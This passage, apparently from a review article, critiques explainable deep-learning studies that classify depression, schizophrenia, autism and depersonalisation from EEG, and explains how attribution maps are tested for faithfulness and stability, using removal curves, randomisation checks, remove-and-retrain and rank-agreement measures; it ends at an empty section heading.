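F7 appears again in *Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response*, which used Grad-CAM to explain a network that separates patients with depression from healthy people. The paper lists F7, F3, P3 and C4 as the most important electrodes, but it also lists F3 among the less involved ones. For a second network, which predicted who would respond to SSRIs (a common class of antidepressants), the text lists F3 and F7, but a figure caption lists F7 and F4. Grad-CAM is also poorly suited to locating electrodes.

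Another approach is to explain a network that receives named measurements instead of voltages. Khaleghi, Cakir and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for depression detection in neurological patients using EEG signals*, used a public table of 31 EEG features from 232 people with conditions such as epilepsy and multiple sclerosis, half of whom also had depression. They report 98 percent accuracy on a test set of 70, which may be an average over several runs, since no whole number of correct answers out of 70 rounds to 98 percent. SHAP identified theta power and the ratio of delta to alpha power as important. Khaleghi and colleagues had kept only the highest value of each feature from any brain region, so the explanation cannot show where the activity occurred.

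The table also lacks age, sex, neurological diagnosis and medication. Khaleghi and colleagues mention that the epilepsy drug levetiracetam has been linked to depression in up to 22 percent of patients. If epilepsy or the use of such drugs was more common in the depressed group, the network could use their effects on the EEG to tell the groups apart.

### Schizophrenia

Many schizophrenia studies use the same recordings of 14 patients and 14 controls. *Exploring brain lobe-specific insights in an explainable framework for EEG-based schizophrenia detection* reports that several networks have scored 98 or 99 percent on them. An 11-layer network by Oh and colleagues reached 98.07 percent when the same people could appear in both the training and test data, but only 81.26 percent when it was tested on people it had not been trained on. An explanation of the higher-scoring version would partly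 describe how the network recognises individuals. Similar maps from several studies of these 28 people would not replicate one another, because any peculiarity of the sample would affect them all.

*Enhancing EEG-Based Schizophrenia Diagnosis with Explainable Multi-Branch Deep Learning* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy per person. The network, MBSzEEGNet, has separate branches for rhythms and for combinations of frequency and location. It classified up to 85.71 percent of people correctly in one resting-state data set and 75.64 percent in another. The first figure equals 24 correct out of 28, so that data set may be the much-used one of 28 people. Saliency maps highlighted the delta and alpha bands and the temporal and right parietal regions. Testing on two data sets is a strength, and the ten-point gap in accuracy shows how much results can depend on the sample.

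Almadhor, Ojo and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable XAI deep EEG model for schizophrenia diagnosis*, studied 49 patients and 32 controls who pressed a button and heard a tone. Their best model, a recurrent network with an attention layer, classified 68 percent of 2,541 test trials correctly. They do not report accuracy per person or mention medication.

Even this figure may be too high. Almadhor and colleagues do not describe splitting the data by person. Patients outnumbered controls by three to two, so the researchers balanced the classes by blending pairs of similar control trials to create artificial ones. Their test set contained 1,271 control trials and 1,270 patient trials, which suggests that they did this before dividing the data. If so, some test trials were probably blends of training trials.

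The study's SHAP and LIME charts identify the inputs only by number, so a reader cannot tell which electrodes or moments they refer to. Four of the highest-ranked inputs are 34085, 34155, 34225 and 34295, which are exactly 70 apart. This spacing suggests that the inputs are listed across 70 channels at one time point, then across the same channels at the next. The four inputs would then be the 66th channel at four successive time points. The recording had 64 scalp electrodes and eight external ones, so if the scalp electrodes come first in the list, this channel was an external one. Laboratories often place external electrodes near the eyes to record eye movements, so it would have been worth translating the numbers into channel names.

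Explanations can also concern connections between electrodes. *Investigating Brain Connectivity with Graph Neural Networks and GNNExplainer* (2022) treated electrodes as points in a graph and used GNNExplainer, which searches for a small set of connections that preserves the network's prediction. The participants were healthy people and patients with schizophrenia, some of whom had auditory hallucinations. The important connections were mainly in the left hemisphere in healthy people but not in patients. When healthy people listened to sounds, the network consistently relied on the periods from 20 to 50 and 90 to 170 milliseconds. The paper suggests a link to the weaker response to sounds in schizophrenia, one of the most frequently replicated EEG findings in the disorder.

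### Autism and ADHD

Martelli, Colella and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 11 studies that applied an explicit explanation method to EEG from people with autism or infants at risk of it. Five used deep networks and six used simpler models. The samples ranged from 15 to 293 people, the ages from 3 months to 68 years and the number of electrodes from 3 to 129. Nine of the studies did not report medication.

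Martelli and colleagues describe increased gamma and reduced alpha activity as a consistent finding in autism, but the studies they reviewed only partly fit this description. The largest, by Carson and colleagues, found more gamma activity at the back of the head in autistic children. A study of infants also highlighted gamma, but over the left frontal region and together with delta. Another study found higher alpha power in autistic children.

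Choices made before a classifier is explained, such as how to measure connectivity, can reverse a result. Rogala and colleagues analysed sleep recordings from 18 autistic children and 18 controls using two measures of synchrony between electrode signals. Connectivity in the autistic children was stronger on one measure but weaker in the low beta band on the other, which excludes signals that rise and fall at exactly the same moment. Volume conduction produces such simultaneous signals, so the stronger connectivity on the first measure may not have come from communication between brain areas.

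Shi and colleagues reported that occipital electrodes mattered most in adults and prefrontal electrodes in adolescents. Martelli and colleagues present this as a developmental difference, but the two groups came from different data sets, and the adolescent set had only five controls. Differences in equipment or recording conditions could produce the same result.

Borra and colleagues studied 15 autistic people using a network trained to detect the P300, a brain response to a noticed stimulus, rather than to recognise autism. They found that features from the network correlated with the severity of autism (r = 0.80), but with so few participants the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.93.

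ADHD often occurs together with autism and affects the EEG in its own way. Only one of the 11 studies reported participants' other conditions, and two excluded people who had any, so some of the patterns attributed to autism could be due to ADHD. The low-frequency pattern in Pérez-Rosero and colleagues' ADHD maps would need to appear in a second group of children, and with a different baseline, before it could count as a finding about the disorder.

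### Depersonalisation

People with depersonalisation/derealisation disorder feel persistently detached from their bodies or surroundings. In *Finding neural correlates of depersonalisation/derealisation disorder via explainable CNN-based analysis*, Salami, Andreu-Perez and Gillmeister studied 24 people who scored high on a questionnaire about such experiences and 19 who scored low. None had been selected by clinical diagnosis. Participants saw an angry face, then felt a touch on one hand while watching a pencil touch a hand on a screen.

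The network resembled EEGNet and was trained both to predict the questionnaire score and to sort the participants into two clusters. Salami and colleagues trained it on all the participants, holding none out, because they wanted to find markers rather than make diagnoses. They inspected the network's filters for promising electrodes and time windows, and compared the results with maps from LRP and a related method, deep Taylor decomposition. They then tested whether the groups differed in the recordings themselves, which few explanation studies do.

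Five responses differed between the groups, with p-values from 0.005 to 0.027. One was the P45, which occurs about 45 milliseconds after a touch, over the side of the brain opposite the touched hand. It differed for both left-hand and right-hand touches. LRP also pointed to activity at FCz between 150 and 250 milliseconds, but the groups did not differ significantly there.

These p-values are too low because the network had already been used to look for differences among the same 43 people. The tests also compared the network's clusters, which placed two high scorers in the low group. This grouping increased the difference in one response at C3 from 0.70 to 0.80 standard deviations.

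Salami and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple tests, and say that only two of their five results would pass at a false discovery rate of 20 percent. With only five tests, all five would pass even at 5 percent, so their statement can be right only if the correction counted more than about 40 comparisons. That count may better reflect how many electrodes and time windows they could have chosen.

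The P45 has some support from a separate data set, in which the same researchers used it to distinguish high from low scorers with 85 percent accuracy. The direction of the effect is less certain. An earlier experiment in which people looked at their own faces found a weaker P45 in high scorers, while Salami and colleagues found a stronger one. They suggest that the difference depends on whether people see themselves or someone else.

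### Do studies of the same diagnosis agree?

The table compares the studies of depression and schizophrenia that classified people or trials and reported an accuracy.

| Study | People and medication | Network and explanation | Accuracy | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 40 men with depression, never medicated; 41 controls | Shallow ConvNet; LRP | 100 percent of people | FCz, Oz, FC2, CPz |
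| Ellis and colleagues | 30 with depression, 28 controls; medication not stated | Convolutional; LRP with band removal | 76 percent, balanced, split by person | F7, C3, Cz, C4; frontal delta |
| Khaleghi and colleagues | 116 neurological patients with depression, 116 without; medication unknown | Convolutional; SHAP | 98 percent of people | Delta/alpha ratio, theta |
| Chang and colleagues | Two schizophrenia data sets | Multi-branch; saliency | 85.7 and 75.6 percent of people | Delta, alpha; temporal, right parietal |
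| Almadhor and colleagues | 49 with schizophrenia, 32 controls; medication not stated | Recurrent with attention; SHAP and LIME | 68 percent of trials, no split by person described | Numbered inputs |

Studies of depression have mostly identified different electrodes as important. The occipital region was among the most important in Yi and colleagues' study, but among the least important in Ellis and colleagues' study and in the study of SSRI response. Šarčević and Frid's combined ranking put T6 first, but none of the other studies singles out that electrode for patients.

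The closest agreement is between Ellis and colleagues and the SSRI study. Each lists four leading electrodes, and F7 and C4 are on both lists. Two studies that each picked four of the standard 19 electrodes at random would share at least one electrode 65 percent of the time and at least two 18 percent of the time, so this overlap is weak evidence of a common finding.

The findings on frequency bands are somewhat more consistent, since delta appears in two of the depression studies. But one of those studies used neurological patients, and the feature was a ratio that also changes with alpha. Heitmann and colleagues' pooled results showed a difference only in beta power, which neither study ranks first.

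Several differences in design could account for the conflicts. Yi and colleagues studied only men, because earlier work had found different EEG patterns in men and women with depression. None of their four channels is in the 19-channel set that Ellis and colleagues used, so the two studies could not have identified the same electrodes. Yi and colleagues also looked for channels where relevance differed between patients and controls, while F7 stood out in the other study because its relevance was high in both groups. Yi and colleagues' comparison would not pick out such a channel.

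Signal preparation also affects what an explanation can show. Ellis and colleagues rescaled every channel within each person to the same mean and spread, so their network could not use differences in overall signal strength. Yi and colleagues subtracted the average of all channels, which mixes a little of every electrode's signal into every other. Rogala and colleagues, in their autism study, measured all voltages relative to Fz. This spreads Fz's activity to all other channels and makes Fz itself a flat line, so no explanation could highlight it.

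The three schizophrenia studies overlap too little for a proper comparison. Chang and colleagues used resting recordings and were the only ones to name frequency bands, while the other two studies used responses to sounds or button presses. To find out which of these differences matter, researchers could apply one network and one explanation method to several data sets with the same channels and reference.

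### Weak classifiers and untested explanations

An accurate explanation of a weak classifier can still be of little use. Suppose a network detects a real sign of schizophrenia in some trials and guesses in the rest, with equal numbers of patient and control trials. It would reach the 68 percent accuracy that Almadhor and colleagues report if it detected the sign in 36 percent of trials and guessed correctly in half of the other 64 percent. Guesses would then make up 32 of every 68 correct answers, so a map averaged over correctly classified trials would be almost half noise, and readers could not tell from the map which part was noise.

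Overfitting makes this worse. Almadhor and colleagues' network exceeded 90 percent accuracy on its training trials, but much of what it had learned did not apply to other trials. An explanation can faithfully show those learned rules, which may help a developer find out what went wrong, but it is poor evidence about schizophrenia. High accuracy does not guarantee a useful explanation either. For example, the networks that scored 98 percent were tested without splitting the data by person.

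Few studies tested their explanations. Martelli and colleagues' review lists one of the 11 autism studies, by Mayor Torres and colleagues, as using ROAR (remove and retrain). This method deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network and checks whether accuracy falls. Carson and colleagues checked whether their results recurred when they repeatedly split the data in half. The review also has a column for clinical validation, but for four of the 11 studies the entry only describes how clinicians had diagnosed or assessed the participants, which does not test the explanation.

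Yi and colleagues partly tested their explanations by retraining on selected channels. Salami and colleagues compared the recordings, which tests a claim about the people rather than the network. Almadhor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their explanations. None of these three studies, nor Ellis and colleagues' 2023 study, compared the highlighted inputs with randomly chosen ones, a simple way to check whether the ranking contained any information.

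## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's output depends on. If a classifier identifies patients by a loose electrode at T4, a map that highlights T4 is faithful. Šarčević and Frid point out that post hoc methods only approximate a network's behaviour and are not guaranteed to be faithful, so researchers have to test for faithfulness.

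To test whether an attribution map describes the model, researchers can remove the parts of the input with the highest scores and see whether the output falls. They can also randomise the network's weights or its training labels and see whether the map changes. Or they can train a network on simulated EEG, where they know which part of the signal separates the classes, and see whether the map highlights that part.

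### Removing the highest-scored parts

If a map ranks the channels correctly, removing them from the top of the ranking should lower the output faster than removing them in random order. Let F(0) be the output for the intact segment and F(k) the output after removal of the k highest-ranked channels. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall over K steps:

AOPC = (1/K) × {[F(0) − F(1)] + [F(0) − F(2)] + … + [F(0) − F(K)]}.

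Take a network that gives a patient's segment a probability of depression of 0.9:

| Channels removed | Output, ranked order | Output, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| AOPC | 0.47 | 0.17 |

In the ranked order the falls are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.47. In the random order they are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, which average 0.17, so the gain from the ranking is 0.30. In practice the random figure should be averaged over many orders, since a single order may place an important channel early by chance.

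AOPC values from different studies are not comparable, because they depend on the number of steps, what replaces the removed signal, and whether F is a probability or a logit. Beating a random removal order is weak evidence that a map is faithful. Removing a strong signal changes the input more than removing a weak one, so a map that only ranked channels by amplitude might also beat a random order. Few studies compare their maps with an amplitude ranking.

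Researchers can also run the test in reverse, starting from an empty input and inserting the highest-scored parts first. *Cortical-SSM* (2025) ran both tests on a network that recognises imagined movements. On 100 samples from two data sets, the output rose faster under insertion and fell faster under deletion than when parts were inserted or deleted in random order (p < 0.001).

An average can hide irregularities in the curve. *EEG-MFTNet* (2026) deleted electrodes in order of input times gradient for one person imagining right-hand movements. The network's confidence fell from nearly 0.95 to about 0.75 with 20 percent deleted and to about 0.70 with 40 percent, then rose to about 0.80 with 60 percent. Either some of the later electrodes had lowered the network's confidence in "right hand", or the network was reacting to an input with most electrodes missing, which its training had not included.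 The test covered only the session with the highest accuracy, after extra training to make the network more confident.

### Randomising the network or its labels

An attribution map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is altered or erased. Researchers can test this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, or by training a new network on shuffled labels, and then computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the EEG or the architecture rather than the training.

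*Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026) used networks trained on shuffled labels as a control for maps made by occluding electrodes, frequencies and moments. The nine control networks, each tested on a person left out of its training, reached 26.1 percent accuracy in a four-class task where chance is 25 percent. They had learned nothing useful about the task, so any pattern in their maps must come from something else. Subtracting such control maps from the real ones would show what training on the true labels contributed.

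Passing the check does not show that an explanation describes the model. A procedure that filled a scalp map with pseudorandom numbers seeded by the model's weights would also pass, because the map would change completely whenever the weights changed.

### Simulated EEG with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly which part of a real EEG separates patients from controls, so we cannot use real recordings to check whether an attribution map is right. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (2023), Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal therefore compared twelve explanation methods on simulated EEG. They simulated sources in a model of the head and calculated what 62 scalp channels would record over one second.

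They trained a separate convolutional network for each of three tasks. In the temporal task, brief waves differed in timing, sign or source. In the spectral task, each segment contained a burst of activity in one of four frequency bands. In the spatial task, the source was in the left or the right hemisphere. The added noise ranged from about 2 to 200 times the signal's power (−3.5 to −23 decibels). At the lowest noise level, the networks classified at least 98 percent of segments correctly in every task. At the highest, accuracy fell to 74 percent in the temporal task and 42 percent in the spectral one, where chance is 25 percent, and to 72 percent in the spatial task, where chance is 50 percent.

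For the temporal and spectral tasks, the researchers scored each map by the share of its relevance that fell where the signal was:

relevance mass accuracy = R_within / R_total.

Volume conduction spreads the signal to every channel, so for the spatial task they instead measured how closely the map resembled the true scalp pattern. They also recomputed every map after randomising the labels and, separately, after randomising the weights. The table summarises six of the methods. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network.

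| Method | Temporal task | Spectral task | Spatial task | Map after randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | best | best | good | changed clearly |
| LRP, input times gradient | close behind | close behind | good | changed clearly |
| Plain gradient | good | good | good | barely changed |
| Grad-CAM | poor | poor | among the best | changed clearly |
| Grad-CAM++ | worst | among the worst | good | barely changed |
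| Guided backpropagation | good | good | poor | barely changed |

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or LRP for general use and warn against relying on plain gradients, the most common explanation method in the EEG studies they reviewed. *Inferring Arm Movement Direction from EEG Signals Using Explainable Deep Learning* and *Response coupling with an auxiliary neural signal for enhancing brain signal detection* both followed this advice, choosing DeepLIFT because it had ranked well among explanation methods.

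However, the differences among the three top-ranked methods mean little, because the methods were nearly equivalent when applied to networks with ReLU activations and with an all-zero reference for DeepLIFT. The twelve methods did not include integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME or occlusion.

The spectral result also does not show whether the maps identified the right frequency band. The classes differed in frequency, but the score measured only whether relevance fell within the burst. Because each burst filled 400 to 600 milliseconds of a one-second segment, a map that spread its relevance evenly would score around 0.5, just below the study's threshold of 0.55 for a sensitive method.

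Grad-CAM did well in the spatial task because the network kept the channels separate until its last convolutional layer. EEGNet and InceptionTime mix the channels too early for Grad-CAM to rank them. Grad-CAM's accuracy also fell faster than that of other methods as noise increased. It localized poorly in time because each pooling layer shortens the time axis, leaving a coarse map.

### Gradient maps in other kinds of data

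Plain gradients may not always fail randomisation tests. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal cite earlier work on images by Adebayo and colleagues, in which gradients and Grad-CAM were the only methods to pass. How the gradients' signs are treated could explain part of the conflict. In a two-class network, any change that raises the probability of one class lowers that of the other by the same amount, so a map of the probability's absolute gradients is the same for both classes.

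In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) also found that gradient-based maps did best in the randomisation checks. They used functional MRI data from people who moved parts of the body, looked at pictures, felt heat or thought about a break-up. But when they removed the highest-scored parts of the brain images, gradient-based maps were less faithful than DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients. A method can therefore do well on one test of faithfulness and worse on another.

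They also compared the maps with conventional analyses of the same scans and with a database of more than 13,000 publications. The more faithful methods agreed less with this evidence, partly because a network can depend on signals that contain no information about the task. Researchers who choose the most plausible of several maps may therefore choose one of the less faithful ones.

### Simulations with newer networks

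Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, extended the simulations to foundation models and to integrated gradients and DeepSHAP. They also scored the frequency band itself. Their method converts the scores of individual voltages into scores for frequencies. If the voltages x are weighted sums of frequency components z, so that x = Wz, the score of component i is

φᵢ(z) = zᵢ × Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ × φⱼ(x) / xⱼ.

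The researchers simulated 400 EEG segments, each with activity from one randomly placed source. The segments fell into four classes, which differed in the frequency band of that activity. Two conventional networks and three foundation models learned to distinguish the classes almost perfectly. The highest-scoring band was the correct one in 94 to 100 percent of segments, depending on the network and the method. A similar conversion, used to estimate where in the brain the relevant activity arose, identified the correct one of five regions in 60 to 69 percent of segments, against 20 percent by chance. LRP results cover only the two conventional networks, because the researchers found no stable implementation for the foundation models.

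The frequency result may be weak evidence about the networks. The formula multiplies each score by zᵢ, the strength of that component, so a frequency absent from the segment scores 0 whatever the network does. Shama and colleagues describe no background noise in their simulation. If there was none, nearly all of the signal was in the correct band, and even an untrained network would probably have passed the test. Repeating the analysis with random weights would show whether it would.

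Shama and colleagues then studied seizures, using clinical notes that recorded the region of onset. The region with the highest relevance matched the notes about half the time, compared with 36 percent (45 of 124 patients) for always choosing the right posterior region. A mismatch is not necessarily an error in the map, because a seizure spreads and a network can detect it far from its origin. For a third data set, of 87 autistic people and 90 controls, they judged the maps by whether they agreed with earlier findings, which tests plausibility.

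### Rank correlations for five foundation models

In September 2026, Ma and Wang published a removal test of explanations for foundation models fine-tuned on clinical EEG. They applied six explanation methods to five models (CBraMod, LaBraM, EEGPT, BIOT and EEGMamba). The depression data came from 34 patients and 30 controls. Two collections from Temple University Hospital provided normal and abnormal clinical EEGs and labelled events such as epileptic discharges.

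They defined the AOPC and the gain over random removal, but their tables report a different measure. They masked one channel at a time by replacing it with its mean, and recorded the average fall in output:

Δᵢ = average of [f(x) − f(x with channel i masked)].

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the attribution scores and these falls. The correlation is 1 if both rank the channels in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows some of the results.

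| Model and data | Class | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, depression | Controls | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.34 |
| CBraMod, depression | Patients | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| CBraMod, clinical EEG | Normal | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| CBraMod, clinical EEG | Abnormal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| LaBraM, clinical EEG | Normal | −0.15 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| LaBraM, clinical EEG | Abnormal | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
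| BIOT, clinical EEG | Normal | −0.35 | −0.41 | 0.65 |
| BIOT, clinical EEG | Abnormal | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The depression results cover only CBraMod and EEGMamba. For both models, Grad-CAM's correlation was negative in healthy controls, but not significantly. On the clinical EEGs, only 3 of LaBraM's 12 correlations and 2 of BIOT's 12 were significantly positive. No method was consistently best, and integrated gradients ranged from nearly perfect to useless depending on the model. Testing a method on one network therefore doesn't show how faithful it will be on another.

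Ma and Wang suggest that LaBraM and BIOT may have had low correlations because the models performed worse on the task, since attribution can be faithful only if a model has learned meaningful patterns. Strictly, an explanation can also be faithful to a bad classifier. But if no single channel affects the output much, the order of the falls in output is mostly noise, and no attribution map can match it.

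The correlation also favours some methods over others. Masking one channel and measuring the fall is a form of occlusion, so occlusion should score close to 1 by construction. For BIOT on the normal EEG, it scored −0.41. The two calculations must have differed in some detail, such as the replacement signal or the size of the masked part, and that detail was enough to make the correlation negative. Correlations for the other methods may be just as sensitive to it.

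Ma and Wang used only confident, correct classifications, so their results do not cover borderline cases, where a clinician would most want an explanation. For the clinical EEGs, their table lists one person per class. The p-values describe agreement across the channels of those two people's recordings and cannot show that other people's maps are equally faithful.

The tests of timing are weaker still, and the table's significance stars are unreliable. Three of the models divided each segment into only five time patches, which can be ordered in 120 ways, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1/120, or 0.008. Yet the table marks EEGMamba's correlation of 1.00 with SHAP as significant at p < 0.001. For BIOT, which has nine patches, the table marks a correlation of 0.636 as significant but not the larger correlation of 0.771.

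For the depression data, Ma and Wang show curves for removing several channels in succession. In both patients and controls, CBraMod's output fell faster when they removed channels in the order ranked by integrated gradients than when they removed them at random. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the single-channel correlations, because successive removal can reveal channels that the model can use in place of one another.

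### Unnatural inputs and redundant channels

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separated the effect of losing information from the effect of an unnatural input. They fine-tuned foundation models on intact recordings and then dropped each channel with a probability of one half. Some of the models accept any number of channels, so the researchers could either set a dropped channel to zero or leave it out. Averaged over eight data sets, BrainOmni lost 12.8 percentage points of accuracy when dropped channels were set to zero but only 2.4 points when they were left out. NeuroRVQ lost 11.9 and 4.8 points, respectively.

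Flat signals thus caused about four fifths of BrainOmni's loss. A removal test that sets channels to zero would mainly measure this effect. Comparing ranked with random removal helps, because both produce the same number of flat channels, but a flat signal may disturb the network more at some electrodes than at others. Networks such as EEGNet have a fixed number of inputs, so a researcher has to put something in place of each removed channel.

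Širca and colleagues also silenced whole regions of the scalp, and on average accuracy fell more for the region expected to matter for a task than for a control region. In two data sets on real and imagined movement, most models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers attributed this to eye movements and left both data sets out of their attribution analysis. Yet these data sets would have been a good test of the attribution maps, because a faithful map should have highlighted the control electrodes, even if that looked implausible.

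Redundant channels cause the opposite error: the output stays the same although the network uses the removed signal. Consider a network with three channels, each either present (1) or absent (0), and the output

f = 0.2 + 0.5 × min(1, a + b) + 0.2 × c.

Suppose channels a and b carry the same source, and the model needs only one of them to use it. With a, b and c all present, the output is 0.9. Masking a or b alone changes nothing, while masking c alone lowers the output by 0.2, so Ma and Wang's correlation would favour a map that ranks c first. Successive removal favours a map that ranks a and b first. Removing channels in the order a, b, c takes the output from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, an average drop (AOPC) of 0.40. The order c, a, b takes it to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, an average drop of 0.37. Only successive removal shows that the source shared by a and b contributes most to the output.

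Overlapping time windows create the same problem. *Beyond Flattened Tokens* cut the signal into 500-millisecond patches starting every 50 milliseconds, then zeroed one patch without changing its neighbours. Adjacent patches share 90 percent of their signal, so the network still received almost everything in the zeroed patch. A small effect in this test therefore does not show that the signal in that patch was unimportant.

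Removing a whole region may not be enough either. In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, a network that recognised imagined movements was 12.6 percent more accurate when its input included the moment a visual cue appeared. The researchers suspected that parietal electrodes were picking up responses to the cue, but after they removed those channels, including that moment still improved accuracy by 9.2 percent. Other electrodes evidently carried much of the same information.

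### Retraining after removal

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to solve the problem of unnatural inputs. Researchers compute a map for every training and test example, set the highest-scored share of each input to zero, and train a new network on what remains:

x̃ = (1 − M) × x,

where M is 1 for removed inputs and 0 for the others. If the new network's accuracy drops sharply, the map found information that the task requires. As *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains, earlier removal tests altered only the test data, so the network faced inputs unlike those it had trained on. After retraining, zeros are no longer a surprise.

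The result describes the data more than the original network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* notes that the accuracy the new network can reach depends on the mutual information between the altered inputs and the classes, which is how much the inputs still reveal about the class. If the first network used only T4 and the same source also reaches T6, removing T4 and retraining may not reduce accuracy. A perfectly faithful map would then appear to have failed. This is a serious limitation for scalp EEG. For example, Yi and colleagues' retrained depression classifier needed only a few of its 62 channels.

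The choice of removed channels can also reveal the class. Suppose the maps highlight O1 for controls and F3 for patients. After removal, controls have a flat O1 and patients a flat F3, so a new network can classify everyone by which channel is flat. Accuracy then stays high, which makes correct maps look wrong. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that found problems with replacing inputs by a fixed value, and describes later variants such as ROAD (remove and debias) and Eval-X.

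In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) applied ROAR to recordings of 40 autistic and 48 typically developing adolescents. Their networks identified which of four emotions a face on the screen expressed, not whether the participant was autistic. Average accuracy was 93 percent in the autistic group and 86 percent in the typically developing group. Each participant saw 48 faces, and the researchers trained on 47 trials and tested on the remaining one, so a single pass through the data required 4,224 networks. The computation needed to repeat this for every method and level of removal is one reason few studies use ROAR.

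They averaged the maps over people and emotions within each group and removed the same points from every trial. This prevents the gaps from revealing the emotion, but it tests an average map, not the explanation of any single trial. It is also unclear how much they removed at each step. They call r the removal rate, but by their formula a point stays in if its relevance is at most r, so a higher r would remove fewer points.

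The methods beat the baselines only at some settings. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, differed significantly from random removal at r = 0.7 and 0.9. LRP had a significant effect at 0.2 in both groups and at 0.7 only in the autistic group. At the two higher settings for SmoothGrad, removing stretches of 47 consecutive time points from a channel, in order of relevance, reduced accuracy more than removing single points. Neighbouring voltages in an EEG are so similar that removing scattered points leaves most of the information in place.

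Mayor-Torres and colleagues found that the best method depended on the exact setting. They recommend starting with SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, because it is the easiest to implement.

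## Stability: whether an explanation survives retraining or a change of method

A faithful map describes one trained network. If retraining that network produces a different map, the first map was accurate but a poor guide to what such networks generally learn from the recordings. Maps can also change when researchers apply a different explanation method to the same network.

### What can change a map

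In five-fold cross-validation, each network has its own starting weights, training participants and test participants. If the five maps differ, any of the three could be the cause. To find out which, researchers have to change one thing at a time:

| Source of variation | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | Starting weights and order of training segments | Training people, segments explained, method |
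| Cross-validation fold | Training people | Random seed, segments explained, method |
| Person | The person whose segments are explained | Network, method |
| Segment | The segment, from the same person | Network, method |
| Baseline | The reference input | Network, segment, method |
| Explanation method | The method | Network, segment and, where possible, baseline |

To isolate the effect of the fold, a study needs extra participants whom none of the networks has seen, because in ordinary five-fold cross-validation each person is in the training or validation data of four of the five networks.

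Methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP add randomness because they test a random sample of altered inputs. This randomness is probably a smaller problem than retraining. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared the two effects in networks trained on data from online courses. Importance scores varied much more between five networks with different random seeds than between five repeats of the explanation. In two courses, the repeats hardly differed.

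Research on text offers a good design for measuring the effect of retraining. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 classifiers with different seeds and kept a set that did not differ significantly in accuracy. It then compared LRP maps only for texts that all of these networks put in the same class. LRP always gives the same map for the same network and input, so any difference between the maps came from training. An EEG study could use the same design, with EEG segments in place of texts.

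### Measures of agreement

Imagine that two retrained networks rank five channels as follows, from most to least important:

| Network | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T6 | O2 | F4 | T4 | Cz |
| B | T6 | F4 | O2 | Cz | T4 |

Kendall's tau compares every pair of channels. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite order, then for n channels

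τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Here two of the ten channel pairs change order (O2 and F4, T4 and Cz), so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of top channels, as the number they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The top three channels are the same in both rankings, so J = 1. The two top-two lists share only T6 out of three distinct channels, so J = 0.33. Long lists inflate J. With 19 channels, two top-15 lists must share at least 11, so J cannot fall below 0.58 even if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

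The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a channel's score across networks divided by its mean. If T6 scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five networks, the coefficient is 1.58/3 = 0.53. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on the scale of each network's scores, so doubling every score in one network usually changes the coefficient but not the ranking.

Feature rankings are better than raw scores for comparing different explanation methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 considered raw scores from different methods not comparable. Most judged whether methods agreed by looking at the top features, their order and their signs.

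### Why equally accurate networks can use different channels

Training optimizes only the network's outputs, so when several combinations of channels give the same output, the data do not determine which one the network will learn. Volume conduction makes many combinations nearly equivalent. Subtracting the all-channel average, a common preprocessing step, makes some exactly equivalent, because T4, for example, then equals minus the sum of the other 18 channels.

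One network could compute its output from T4 alone, and another could add up the other 18 channels and reverse the sign. The two would give identical outputs for every recording prepared in this way, and so have identical accuracy. Yet input times gradient would assign all the attribution to T4 in the first network and none to T4 in the second, and both maps would be faithful. Real networks usually fall between these extremes, and their position depends partly on their random starting weights.

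Small samples add to the problem because each training set contains its own accidental differences between patients and controls, and a network can use these along with any real ones. There may also be several real differences, each enough to classify most people.

### What happens after retraining

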